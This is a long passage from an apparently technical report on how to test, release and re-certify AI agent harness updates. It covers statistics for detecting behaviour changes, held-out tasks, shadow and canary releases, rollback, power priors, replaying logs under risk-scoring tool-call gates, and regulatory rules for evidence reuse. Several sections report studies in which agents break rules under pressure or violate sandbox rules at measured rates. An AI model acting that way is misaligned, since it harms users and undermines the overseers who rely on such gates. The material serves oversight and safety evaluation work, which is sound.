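A pass or fail result gives the tester very little information about a run that may have taken a hundred steps. Token use and the number of tool calls take a wide range of values, so the tester can detect a consistent shift in them with far fewer tasks than it takes to detect a change in pass rate.

Suppose token use on the same task typically differs by a factor of 1.5 between identical runs, as Alier Forment and colleagues found on their GitHub task. On a logarithmic scale, that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.6 for the difference between two runs. The same sample-size formula applies, with 0.6² in place of *f* and the logarithm of the increase in place of *d*. Detecting a 20% increase takes about 85 tasks. Detecting a 52% increase, like the one in Qwen Code v0.1.5, where the pass rate did not change, takes about 16.

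Bhardwaj combined measurements of this kind, including token use and the structure of the steps, into a "behavioural fingerprint". Tests based on fingerprints detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time, while tests based on pass rates detected none. The pass rate stayed at 100% throughout, so the experiment doesn't show that the changes were harmful. The tasks were also tiny, averaging about 100 to 560 tokens per run depending on the model.

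A shift in cost is therefore a reason to read some transcripts, but not enough to reject a release. A drop in cost can also be misleading, because an agent that gives up early costs less to run.

### Tasks that nobody used for tuning

If a developer keeps adjusting a harness until it does better on a set of tasks, the improvements may work only on those tasks. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, measured how large this effect can be when language models make the adjustments.

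Lehmann and Vahdati used ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle-game benchmark on which GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on the harness. Each model wrote a harness for itself, played five development games through it, and received the scores, costs and logs. It then revised the harness twice, with no human edits. Seven models took part, two of them at two effort levels, and each of these nine combinations started from scratch three times, giving 27 series of three versions. They ran all 81 versions on the five development games and on 20 others not used in the revisions, for a total of 2,025 evaluations.

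| | Development games | Held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the first version | 26.1 | 24.5 |
| Average change after two revisions | +8.4 | +2.8 |

The 95% interval for the held-out gain runs from a loss of 1.44 points to a gain of 7.35, so the revisions may not have improved performance in general. The two sets of games had similar scores at the start and differed only after the revisions. A developer who looked only at the five development games would have credited the revisions with three times the gain measured on the held-out games.

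The averages also hide losses. The held-out score rose in 15 of the 27 series and fell in 12, and the average change for a single game ranged from a gain of 20 points to a loss of 15. Some of the smaller changes are due to chance. When Lehmann and Vahdati ran one unchanged harness ten times on the held-out games, its score ranged from 43.4 to 55.4. Cost did not reliably predict quality. Of the 18 series that became cheaper to run, five gained more than 5 points on the held-out games, three lost more than 5, and the other ten changed by 5 or less.

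All the revisions had passed a basic check that the harness ran. The models could have kept the previous version, but none did. If the developer had kept whichever of the three versions scored highest on the development games, the held-out gain would have been 4.5 points, with an interval from 0.8 to 8.7. This rule would have kept the original harness in nine series and cut losses from 12 to 5. Development tasks can therefore help reject bad revisions even though they exaggerate the benefit of good ones. Lehmann and Vahdati thought of the rule only after they had the held-out results, so it still needs a fresh test.

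Five games are a very small development set, and a human team tuning on hundreds of tasks would probably see a smaller gap. But the problem also occurred on SEAGym, another benchmark that Lehmann and Vahdati cite. A system there completed 39 of 40 harness updates while its success on test tasks fell by 14.5 points.

The remedy is to withhold some tasks from the developers. In VeRO, the software blocks the coding agent from accessing the test tasks, chooses the best version on a separate validation set, and runs the test tasks only at the beginning and the end. If a team retunes its harness whenever the held-out results are disappointing, the held-out tasks gradually become development tasks, and the team needs new ones.

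### Why rare harms need other tests

A comparison large enough to detect a 5-point drop in success is much too small to detect changes in rare harm. If 410 runs contain no harmful action, the true harm rate could still be as high as 0.7%. A team would need about 23,500 runs of each version on ordinary tasks to detect an increase in the harm rate from 0.1% to 0.2%.

Testing is more efficient with tasks that tempt or pressure the agent into breaking a rule. If the old version breaks the rule in 10% of such tasks, about 200 tasks per version are enough to detect a doubling to 20%. The comparison shows only whether the update has made the agent more likely to break the rule in the situations the team thought of. The tasks are deliberately unusual, so the 10% is not an estimate of harm in everyday use.

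A team can check for some dangers without statistics. It can compare every tool's permissions before and after the update, confirm that blocked actions are still blocked, and simulate a lost reply from a payment service to see whether the new retry rule charges a customer twice. Some test sessions should also include long pauses and several compactions, because ordinary tasks can leave out conditions that matter, as Claude Code's idle-session bug showed.

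### Running the new version without letting it act

In a shadow run, the developer sends copies of real requests to the new version while users still get the old version's work. The new version can edit a copy of the files, and the harness records any email or payment it proposes instead of sending it. This tests the new version on kinds of requests that nobody put in the regression set. The developer can see whether the new version crashes, costs more or proposes actions that the old one didn't.

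Shadow runs become less informative once the two versions act differently. Suppose the old version of an airline agent asks a customer which of two bookings to cancel, while the new version proposes to cancel one immediately. The customer's next message answers a question that the new version never asked, so the rest of the conversation is of little use for testing the new version. Shadow runs work better for a coding agent that can finish the whole job in a copy of the repository.

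The developer also has to supply believable responses to the actions the harness holds back. Microsoft (2026) describes a proxy, a program that answers in place of a website or an MCP server. The agent uses the same address as in production and receives a response the developer has prepared. This makes the experiment repeatable and lets a developer try a new response format before changing the real server. But the agent encounters only the responses and faults the developer thought to prepare.

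### A small share of users

Next, the developer runs a canary release, giving the new version to a small, randomly chosen share of users. Random selection matters because volunteers for early releases may do different work from other users and notice different faults. Assigning versions by user rather than by request keeps a long session from switching versions halfway.

Suppose users start 100,000 runs a day and 1% of users get the new version, so it handles about 1,000 runs a day. The group on the old version is so large that nearly all the uncertainty in the comparison comes from the new version's runs. A drop in success from 90% to 88% would take about 2,100 of those runs to detect, or two days. A rise in the harm rate from 0.1% to 0.2% would take about 15,700, or 16 days. Over those 16 days, the update would cause about 16 additional harmful runs, compared with 1,600 if every user had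 it. Runs by the same person tend to resemble each other, so detecting either change would take longer than these estimates.

These figures apply only if the developer knows which runs succeeded. In real use, nobody grades most of the work, so developers rely on indirect signs such as complaints, repeated requests and edits that the user undoes. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe how Cursor, a company that makes a coding agent, judges changes by both stored tests and experiments in real use. By Cursor's own account, scores on its benchmark agree with its measurements from real use. Any team can benefit from making the same comparison. If scores on a regression set improve while users undo more of the agent's edits, the set probably no longer represents their work.

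Anthropic likewise uses production monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions on randomly assigned users, alongside its stored tests for Claude Code. Cursor's engineers spend weeks adapting the harness to each new model before its release, so an experiment may have to compare the new model and harness with the old model and harness.

A developer who checks the canary's results every day needs a sequential rule, for the same reason as in testing before release. The rule for widening a release should be stricter than the rule for stopping it. Withdrawing a harmless update delays it by only a few days, so one serious incident can justify withdrawal without a statistical test. The canary's share can then grow in steps, each long enough to reveal problems that appear only in long or interrupted sessions.

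### Rolling back

Rolling back means returning users to the old version. The developer should keep that version ready to run and decide in advance what would trigger a rollback, because a bad result is easy to explain away after weeks of work on an update.

Rolling back a harness change restores the old software but doesn't undo the agent's actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file that had no backup. The new version may also have saved notes or settings that the old one can't read, and a rollback of the harness doesn't reverse changes to an outside tool server. Developers should test the rollback, including with sessions that began under the new version.

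During a staged release, two colleagues using the same product and model may be running different harnesses, and a rollback can change the version again within days. A team that relies on its own results should therefore log the harness version that ran each task, not just the latest version the vendor has announced.

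## How much of the old record can be kept?

After an update, a team that logs which version ran each task has a long record of the old version and a short one of the new. It can count the old results in full, give them partial weight or drop them. This choice can change the team's upper limit on the failure rate by a factor of almost seven.

### What a clean record proves

An unbroken series of successes puts a limit on how often an agent is likely to fail. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

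upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The numbers of clean runs in the middle column of this table come from *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system. The last column shows how many runs the same limit requires if one fails.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failure | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
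| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

Srivastava stresses that a bound on the failure rate does not measure the rate itself. After 299 runs without a failure, the true rate could be just under 1% or a thousand times lower.

The formula also depends on conditions that agent records often don't meet. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, lists them for a simple case: the test tasks match real use, the configuration stays fixed, the grader is accurate and the runs are independent. Correlated runs can contain far less information than the same number of independent ones. For example, if 2,000 runs come from 50 software projects with 40 runs each, and outcomes within a project have a correlation of 0.1, they contain about as much information as 2,000/(1 + 39 × 0.1) ≈ 410 independent runs.

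### Pooling, resetting and discounting

An update breaks the condition that the configuration stays fixed. Suppose the old version of an agent failed 4 of 2,000 tasks, and the new version has completed 100 without a failure. Assume all runs are independent and the mix of tasks hasn't changed.

If the team pools the records, it has 4 failures in 2,100 runs and a 95% upper bound of about 0.44%. This assumes the update left the failure rate unchanged. If the team resets the record, it has only the 100 clean runs, and the bound is 2.95%. A reset requires no assumption about how the two versions compare, but it discards 2,000 results that may still be informative.

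A power prior gives the old record partial weight. Statisticians use it in clinical trials to combine new patients with patients from earlier studies. *Bayesian methods in clinical trials* defines it as follows, where θ is the unknown rate and *L* is the probability of the old data at each possible value of θ:

prior for the new study ∝ *L*(θ | old data)ᵃ × initial prior

The weight *a* ranges from 0, which ignores the old data, to 1, which counts them in full. For data with two possible outcomes, *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* gives the resulting prior as a Beta(*ax* + *c*, *ay* + *d*) distribution, where *x* and *y* are the numbers of old failures and successes, and *c* and *d* are the parameters of the initial prior.

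With a weight of 0.25, the old record counts as 1 failure in 500 runs. Adding the 100 new runs gives 1 failure in 600 runs. Setting *c* = 1 and *d* = 0 makes the method match the reset bound at a weight of 0 and the pooled bound at a weight of 1. The upper bound is then the 95th percentile of Beta(2, 599), which is 0.79%.

| Weight | What the old record counts as | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
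|---|---|---|
| 0 (reset) | Nothing | 2.95% |
| 0.05 | 0.2 failures in 100 | 1.7% |
| 0.25 | 1 failure in 500 | 0.79% |
| 0.5 | 2 failures in 1,000 | 0.57% |
| 1 (pooling) | 4 failures in 2,000 | 0.44% |

If the team can accept a failure rate of up to 1%, even a weight of 0.25 is enough to approve the new version. If its limit is 0.5%, the weight has to be close to 1.

### Where the weight comes from

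A team can't work out the weight from the old data alone, because they contain no results from the new version. If two teams each have a record of 4 failures in 2,000, and one then corrects a typing error in a help message while the other replaces every tool, only the first team has good reason to keep most of its record. Nothing in the old results shows this difference. *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* describes the difficulty of choosing the weight as the main criticism of the method.

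A small amount of new data doesn't help much either. If the failure rate were still 0.2%, there would be an 82% chance that 100 new runs all succeed. If the update had raised the rate to 1%, that chance would still be 37%.

Statisticians have tried treating the weight as another unknown and estimating it from both datasets. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) shows that this works badly even when the two datasets are enormous and match perfectly. If the analyst starts with every weight equally likely, the average weight rises only from 0.5 to 0.6. The paper explains that two datasets give little information about how much datasets differ, however many observations each contains. *ANPP* (2024) reports a proof that if the datasets really do differ, even slightly, the weight goes to zero as they grow.

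A team could learn more from its earlier updates, since each one gives another pair of versions to compare. Suppose that updates shift the agent's true pass rate up or down with a standard deviation of τ, and that sampling error gives the old pass rate a standard deviation of *s*. The old record then predicts the new pass rate with variance *s*² + τ² instead of *s*², so a reasonable weight is:

*a* = *s*² / (*s*² + τ²)

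For the team with 190 successes in 200 runs, *s* is about 1.5 points. If updates typically shift the pass rate by 3 points, the weight is about 0.21, and the old record is worth about 42 runs. With 20,000 old runs and the same pass rate, it would be worth only about 53. A longer record gives a more precise pass rate for the old version, but it can't reduce the uncertainty about how much the update changed that rate.

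To estimate τ, the team would need to test many releases on the same tasks, as Ben Sghaier and colleagues did with Qwen Code. Even their 35 releases gave only a rough estimate of the lasting differences. The formula assumes the latest update is typical, so the team should lower the weight if it can see that the update changed something unusually important.

### When the new version should be better

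Developers usually release an update because they expect it to be an improvement, so it seems reasonable to assume that the new version is at least as reliable as the old one and that the old record is a safe guide. Regulators in other fields accept similar arguments. In the United States, a new medical device can qualify for simplified approval if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe as before.

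Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, work out how strong this argument is. They write *c* for the assessor's confidence that the new system's failure rate is no higher than the old one's. They then use the combination of beliefs that gives the highest expected failure rate for the new system while remaining consistent with what the assessor has stated.

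If the assessor knows that the old failure rate is *p*, the worst case before any tests is:

expected failure rate of the new system = 1 − *c*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.1% and *c* = 90%, this is about 10%. The assessor hasn't said how bad the new system might be in the other 10% of cases, so in the worst case it always fails. Even with *c* = 100%, the result only falls to 0.1%, because "no worse" doesn't imply any improvement.

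Failure-free tests quickly rule out a system that always fails. The table is for an assessor who is 99% sure that the old failure rate was below 0.1%. Littlewood and colleagues report several of the table's values, and the others follow from their formulas.

| Confidence that the new system is no worse | No tests | 10 clean tests | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 2.8% | 0.39% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
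| 90% | 11% | 0.51% | 0.14% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 99% | 2.1% | 0.17% | 0.11% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

Prior confidence matters most when the team has run few new tests. Raising it from 50% to 90% cuts the worst case by almost two thirds after 100 clean tests, but makes almost no difference after 10,000.

No number of clean tests can bring the worst-case failure rate below 0.1%. The assessor has stated only that the old rate was probably 0.1% or lower and that the new rate is probably no higher than the old one. Both statements would be true if both rates were exactly 0.1%, so the cautious calculation never assumes anything better. To get a lower worst case, the assessor has to say how likely it is that the old system's failure rate was well below 0.1%.

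Littlewood and colleagues show that using the probability distribution for the old system's failure rate directly as the starting point for the new system is too optimistic, even if the new system is certain to be no worse. In one of their examples, the old failure rate averages about 0.1%. After 100,000 tests of the new system without a failure, its expected failure rate could be as high as 0.0026%, while reusing the old distribution gives about 0.0009%.

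An improvement can make remaining faults harder to find. If the old system might have failed once in 100 uses, a few hundred tests would probably have exposed the problem. If the update reduced that rate to once in 50,000, the new system is better, but it could easily pass the same tests with the fault still present. Starting from the old distribution leaves out this possibility and so overstates how much passing the tests shows.

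The argument fails altogether if "no worse" is false. A replacement component can meet its specification better than the old one did and still make the whole system less reliable if the specification was wrong for that system. A similar error can occur when the software stays the same but its use changes. Engineers reused part of the Ariane IV rocket's guidance system in Ariane V because they mistakenly believed that conditions in the new rocket would be no more demanding.

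High confidence that a revised agent harness is no worse than the old one is hard to justify. In Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment, almost half of the series of harness revisions lowered the score on held-out games. Some of those drops were due to chance, and a human team might do better, but the result supports a confidence much closer to 50% than to 99%. Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50% as a cautious value for a bug fix, since programmers succeed more often than they make things worse.

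### Replaying old runs under a new gate

A power prior reduces the weight of every old run by the same factor. For some changes, a team can instead work out which runs the change would have affected. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) does this for a gate that checks tool calls. A second model gives each call a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, a stopping gate ends the run, while a retry gate refuses the call and lets the agent try something else.

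Their method takes logs from an agent whose gate let everything through, and applies the new gate's rule to the recorded scores. Each run then falls into one of three groups:

- The new gate never acts, so the run would have gone exactly as it did, and its result still counts.
- The new gate stops the run. The log shows everything up to that point, and the team has to decide how to value a stopped task.
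- The new gate refuses a call and the agent continues. The log can't show what would have happened next.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a four-step run whose risk scores are 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. With a threshold of 0.94, a stopping gate would end the run at the third step, before the call takes effect. It would have prevented harm at the fourth step but not at the second, so if the log records only that harm occurred somewhere in the run, we can't tell whether the gate would have prevented it. With a retry gate, the agent would have responded to a refusal that never happened in the logged run, so even with a perfect log we can't know how the run would have ended.

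The method is valid only if the model, tools and users stay the same and the agent receives the same inputs until the gate first acts. In Codex, approval settings also change the prompt, so a new setting could alter a run from its first step.

For stopping gates, the predictions were close to live results. Using 1,000 logged runs of a command-line agent, replay predicted a harm rate of 3.9%, where harm means violating the sandbox's stated rules. The live rate was 3.0%, a difference within the 3-point margin the researchers had set beforehand. Replay also passed this test with a stronger agent and with an airline agent. The airline test was less demanding because the gate lowered harm by only about 5 points, which makes a 3-point margin relatively large.

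The 3.9% also depends on counting a stopped run as doing no further harm. The gate stopped 372 of the 1,000 runs before any harm occurred. If people finished those tasks some other way and caused harm in a share *h* of them, the total would be 3.9% + 37.2% × *h*, which would pass 10% once *h* reached about 16%. A team can't learn *h* from the log, because no logged run was stopped.

Old runs are much more useful when their logs record when harm occurred. On a separate set of 300 runs, the log gave a 95% upper limit of 6.4% on harm under the stopping gate. When Zhao and colleagues removed the timing of harm from the same log, the limit rose to 15.9%.

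### Two retry gates and 7,200 runs

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether 7,200 logged runs were enough to decide on two retry gates. They would approve a gate only if they could be confident that it kept harm to at most 25% of runs and task success at 37% or higher. Gate 2 had a lower threshold than Gate 1, so it refused more calls.

| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the gate would refuse a call | 14% | 41% |
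| Possible harm rate, from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Runs restarted at the first refusal | 1,032 | 2,929 |
| Harm rate predicted with the restarted runs | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate in live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision, predicted and live | Reject | Approve |

Neither decision could be made from the log alone, because both ranges include 25%. The low end of each range would be right if the agent always gave up after a refusal, and the high end if it broke a rule whenever it had a step left. More logged runs would not narrow these ranges much, because the log contains no refusals.

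The researchers had saved a copy of the sandbox before each step with a raised risk score. For each gate, they restored the copy from just before its first refusal, refused the call and let the agent continue. Of the 7,200 runs for Gate 2, 4,271 needed no restart, and 387 of these involved harm. In another 92, the first refusal would have come at the last step, so the outcome was already fixed, and 23 involved harm. The other 2,837 continued from the saved copy, and 730 involved harm. The predicted rate is (387 + 23 + 730)/7,200 ≈ 15.8%.

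Simpler ways of reading the log gave less accurate estimates. Treating every refusal as a stop put Gate 1's harm rate at 24.5%, more than 4 points below the live rate. Ignoring the gates put both rates at 34.5%, more than double the live rate for Gate 2.

The restarted runs took about half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to reach both decisions 90% of the time. Zhao and colleagues chose the size of that live test afterwards, using the live results. The comparison also leaves out the calls needed to record the log. A team that had to record the 7,200 runs first would make about twice as many calls as in the live test, so only a team that already has the log would save calls.

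Such a team also needs the saved copies, which took up 441 gigabytes in this experiment. Ordinary logs don't include these copies, but there are partial substitutes. If the gate would have refused the first call, the team can start from a fresh sandbox. For the airline agent, the researchers rebuilt the database by repeating the changes recorded in the log. They then predicted a harm rate of 49.8%, the same as in live runs.

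In all four tests with retry gates, live harm was 0.1 to 0.8 points higher than predicted. These differences are small, but a team whose prediction falls just below its limit should leave some room for error. The agents all came from one family of open-weight models, so the predictions may be more or less accurate for other models.

### When replay leaves nothing to keep

A retry gate has more chances to change a longer run. In a test with up to 40 steps per run, the share of runs the gate left untouched fell from 77% after the first step to 57% by the last. The harm rate could then have been anywhere from 4.3% to 47.3%, based on the log alone.

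When Zhao and colleagues replayed 99 logged runs with the recorded inputs and the same random seeds, the old model reproduced all of them and a new model reproduced none. Changing only the numerical precision or the low-level code that ran the old model left one or two runs identical, although such a change may hardly affect reliability. Replay therefore shows which results a team can carry over exactly, but a run that takes a different path can still end equally well.

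Replay works for changes that don't affect a run until a definite point, such as a stricter gate or a lower token budget. A new system prompt, tool description or effort level can change the agent's first response, so any old run might go differently under the new version. The team then needs new runs, preferably of both versions on the same tasks, and can include the old record only with a weight it can justify.

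## Which changes should reset the record?

A team that gets a new harness every few days can't collect a full new record each time, so it needs a rule for which changes make the old record unusable. The strictest rule is to reset the record after every change. A looser rule is to reset it only when tests detect a difference in behaviour. Several recent proposals fall between these two and base the response on the size of the change and on what each piece of evidence depends on.

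### Resetting after every change

The best argument for always resetting the record is that nobody can reliably tell in advance which changes are harmless. Weeks of testing missed the effect of Anthropic's instruction to be brief, and in Li's sandbox, automatic retries caused more duplicate actions without lowering the share of completed tasks.

The main weakness of resetting the record at every release is that too few runs accumulate between resets. Qwen Code had a stable release about every four and a half days, so a team that collects 200 runs a month would get about 30 from each release. Even if all 30 succeeded, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 9.5%, so the team could never show from its own use that the agent fails less than 5% of the time.

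The team could pay for tests instead. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 runs without a failure. GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw cost roughly $4 a run, and at that price the tests would cost about $1,200 per release. Qwen Code had 44 stable releases in 201 days, so testing them all would cost about $53,000. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% would cost ten times as much. Some teams would put off updates, including security fixes, to avoid the expense.

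Nobody can follow the strict rule to the letter either, because a model provider can change its servers without telling its customers.

### Resetting only after a measured change

Reliability means how often an agent succeeds and how often it does harm. If a change affects neither rate, the old evidence is still valid. Liu and Han found that swapping one mature harness for another typically changed no more outcomes than running the same one twice. The strict rule would discard the record in such cases, even though the swap had no detectable effect.

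But a test can also miss a difference that matters, especially when the harm is rare. A team that ran each version 500 times and saw no difference would have learned almost nothing about whether the rate of harm had doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, yet this rule would let it keep its whole harm record.

A better rule requires evidence that the two versions perform similarly. The team decides beforehand on the largest loss it can accept, and keeps the record only if the whole confidence interval is within that limit. With 410 tasks and a 13% flip rate, the margin of error is about 3.5 points. To show that the loss is under 5 points, the measured loss must be under about 1.5 points.

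Comparing the two versions' success, harm and cost is more useful than checking whether they take the same steps, since even a change in numerical precision altered almost every run that Zhao and colleagues replayed. This comparison can still miss the risk from a new ability, because an agent given an email tool might do all its old tasks exactly as before.

### Matching the response to the change

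The third approach is to work out which evidence a change could affect and retest only that. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) gives an example from hardware development. A new compiler may invalidate the tests of a device's built-in software, but the approval of the device's requirements remains valid. A team can reuse evidence only if it has a complete list of what that evidence depends on and nothing on the list has changed.

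Srivastava addresses this in more detail with the Evidence Validity Register, part of the R-BED method. Each entry states the configuration that produced a piece of evidence, the components the evidence depends on and when someone must review it. The team marks each dependency as critical, relevant or peripheral. When a component changes, the team classes the change as patch, minor or major and looks up how to respond.

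| The evidence's dependency on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means that a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Invalid" amounts to a reset for that piece of evidence. "Retest" falls between the two: until a stated deadline, the team can use the evidence to support what the agent is already allowed to do, but not to make new decisions. For example, an agent that repairs tests could keep repairing them, but the team couldn't rely on the old results to let it deploy code as well.

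Srivastava applies the table to an imaginary customer-service agent. In one test, the tester forces 60 refund requests above the permitted limit, and a check on the server stops them all. A major model change invalidates this evidence because it depends critically on the model. A strict reset would also discard the other three pieces of evidence, but the table requires only a retest of one and a review of another, a monitoring drill. The third, a test of detection speed, is unaffected.

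Srivastava calls the table's entries illustrative defaults and reports no empirical test of them. They also depend on judgments that a team could easily get wrong. In the refund example, the check is supposed to work whatever the model does. If it does, a new model should barely affect the evidence, and marking the dependency as critical leads to needless testing. If the check has a flaw that a new model could exploit, marking the dependency as peripheral would hide the danger. Srivastava does guard against missing entries by requiring a retest after any change larger than a patch when a piece of evidence has no listed dependencies.

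It is harder to list what a piece of evidence depends on for an agent, because the agent's parts affect one another. In Codex, the prompt includes the approval settings, so evidence that depends on the prompt also depends on those settings. A test of long runs also depends on the tool list, because tool descriptions take up context.

The size of a code change is also a poor guide to its effect. Qwen Code v0.1.5 was numbered as a patch, yet token use rose sharply. In Srivastava's table, a patch has no effect on evidence for which the component is merely relevant. A team would do better to class a change by how it could affect the agent's behaviour than by how many lines it altered.

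Small changes can also add up. Srivastava's rules don't model this, and leave each organisation to set a limit on cumulative change. Suppose each release independently shifts the pass rate up or down with a standard deviation of 1 point. After nine releases, about six weeks at Qwen Code's pace, the total shift would have a standard deviation of √9 × 1 = 3 points, even though the team might have classed each release as having no effect.

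### Agent Reliability Profiles

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard document for each agent that a bank or insurer deploys. The document records a claim that the agent is reliable within four limits: how independently it works, where it is used, what actions it may take and what controls contain it. In one example, a coding agent may open pull requests for internal services, but a person must approve every merge. That claim expires after one month or when the model, tools or controls change materially, whichever comes first.

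The changes that ordinarily void a profile are:

- use in a new domain
- permission for a class of action with more serious consequences
- removal of a critical control
- new access
- new ways for agents to delegate work to one another
- a model or harness change that can alter tested behaviour.

A team can check most of this list by comparing settings, without running tests. The last item is much harder to apply because almost any new prompt or tool description can alter behaviour. Taken literally, it would require a reset after nearly every update. Hsu and colleagues want a profile to distinguish changes that void it from those that need partial retesting and those that have no effect, but they list the choice between a full evaluation and limited retesting as an open research question. At Qwen Code's pace, a one-month profile would span several releases, and its validity would depend on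 which of them someone considered material.

A claim can also become false without anyone changing a setting. If the approval logs show that reviewers accept everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues reclassify the agent at a higher tier of autonomy, even though the software still asks for approval. This fits the evidence on habituation.

Hsu and colleagues also mention the simpler option of revoking every profile after a fixed number of days unless someone renews or revalidates it. A time limit would catch unannounced changes and small ones that accumulate, provided that renewal involves new tests and not just the owner's signature.

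### Evidence requirements in VITAL

*VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) covers agents used in drug development. It allows teams to reuse evidence from another evaluation only if the configuration, data, tool permissions, workflow boundary and acceptance criteria are "sufficiently aligned" with those of the agent in use. If an agent recommends hospitals and clinics for a trial, the team must revalidate it after material changes to data sources, ranking rules, component versions, permissions or intended use. As with the profiles, someone has to decide which changes are material.

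Under VITAL, a change can also increase the amount of evidence a team needs. VITAL scores risk by multiplying a base score for autonomy by factors for reversibility, transparency and effect on patients. The site-selection agent scores 5.5 × 1 × 1.25 × 1 ≈ 6.9, which is moderate. If it gained a tool for sending follow-up messages to sites, its base score would rise to 7. If those messages were only partly reversible, the total would be 7 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 1 ≈ 10.9, which is high. Even if every old result remained valid, the record might not contain enough evidence for the agent's new role.

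The numbers in this scale are illustrative. When Burugupalli and colleagues tried a narrower set of multipliers, three of their four example systems dropped to a lower risk category.

The required evidence also depends on the decision. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, express this as a rule:

take action *D* only if Conf(*D* | *E*) > τ(*D*)

Conf(*D* | *E*) is the confidence that the evidence *E* justifies the action *D*. The threshold τ(*D*) is set beforehand and is higher when a mistake would be worse. After an update, a slightly weakened record might still justify letting an agent draft code for review but no longer justify letting it deploy code overnight.

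Burugupalli and colleagues suggest a useful test for any such rule. Assessors would apply it before and after known changes to an agent, without being told which changes should alter the risk. A good rule would require more evidence after dangerous changes but not after trivial ones. Burugupalli and colleagues haven't yet run this test, and neither Srivastava nor Hsu and colleagues report one for their own proposals.

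### Rules in aviation, medicine and other fields

Aviation already has rules for when a change to a software tool invalidates earlier evidence. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes three cases in DO-330, the standard for software tools used in certifying aircraft. If nothing has changed, the earlier qualification still holds. If only the operating environment has changed, the applicant must show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool itself has changed, the applicant must requalify it, but an impact analysis can establish which parts of the old qualification remain valid.

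Like the strict rule, DO-330 treats the old evidence as lapsed by default after a change, but it lets people keep evidence if they can justify doing so. The test is whether the change affects how the tool's output relates to the certification objectives, however small the change looks. This impact analysis is harder for an agent, because nobody can trace every effect of a reworded prompt.

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider specified in advance don't count. A lower pass rate would therefore matter under this rule mainly if it took the system out of compliance,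 for example with the accuracy requirement.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of a medical device submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future modifications, how the maker will test them and what risks they carry. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those modifications without a new submission for each one. A team with a coding agent could similarly decide in advance that tool descriptions may change without resetting the agent's reliability record if permissions stay the same and the relevant regression tasks still pass.

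The closest parallel to an operating record is "proven in use" evidence in IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic control systems. Under the standard, a component's operating history counts as evidence of safety only for a specific configuration with a clearly restricted function. Past conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or sufficiently close, and engineers must analyse any differences. A harness that changes every few days has little time to build up such a history, and an agent with a general-purpose shell is unlikely to meet the requirement for a restricted function.

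| Rule | What it covers | Does it reach AI agents? |
|---|---|---|
| DO-330 | Software tools used in aircraft certification | Only an agent used as such a tool, and aviation's methods fit unpredictable systems poorly |
| Substantial modification, EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems | Yes, if the use is high-risk, such as screening job applicants, but not most coding agents |
| Predetermined change control plan, FDA | Medical devices | Only if the agent is part of a device |
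| Proven in use, IEC 61508 | Parts of safety-related control systems | In principle, but a frequently updated agent would struggle to qualify |

These rules leave large gaps. Hsu and colleagues point out that the model-risk guidance US banking regulators issued in April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI. Zietsman reviewed rules in nine regulated sectors and found none that requires a system prompt or similar document to state when it stops being valid. Teams have to set their own rules for most changes to most agents.

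### Seven changes and two records

The table below is the author's synthesis of the evidence on each component, not a published standard. It separates task success from harm because the same change often affects them differently. Hsu and colleagues make a similar separation by blocking any profile that fails a safety minimum, even if its average performance is high.

"Keep" means counting the old results in full, "discount" means giving them partial weight, and "retest" means comparing both versions on the same tasks before relying on the old results. The evidence is strong where a controlled comparison found a large effect or the conclusion follows from simple logic. It is moderate where the results are mixed or come from few models, and weak where the response is based mostly on inference.

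| Change | Record of task success | Evidence | Record of harm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context handling | Keep for runs too short to trigger it, retest for longer ones | Strong for small windows, otherwise moderate | Keep for short runs, reset where a summary could drop a rule | Moderate |
| Retry rule | Retest, and count wrong answers that the checker accepts | Moderate | Keep for read-only work, reset where repeating an action does damage | Strong |
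| Tool wording | Retest, starting with tasks that use the tool | Weak | Retest if the tool can do damage, otherwise discount | Weak |
| New tool authority | Retest old tasks with the new tool attached | Moderate | Reset for harms the tool makes possible, discount for others | Strong |
| Guardrail swap | Retest on harmless tasks of the usual length | Strong | Reset, or replay old runs if the logs allow it | Strong |
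| Reasoning effort | Retest at the new level | Moderate | Retest | Weak |
| Approval gate removed | Retest without a person, and leave out successes that a person rescued | Weak | Reset, unless logged refusals reveal how often the agent proposed harm | Strong |

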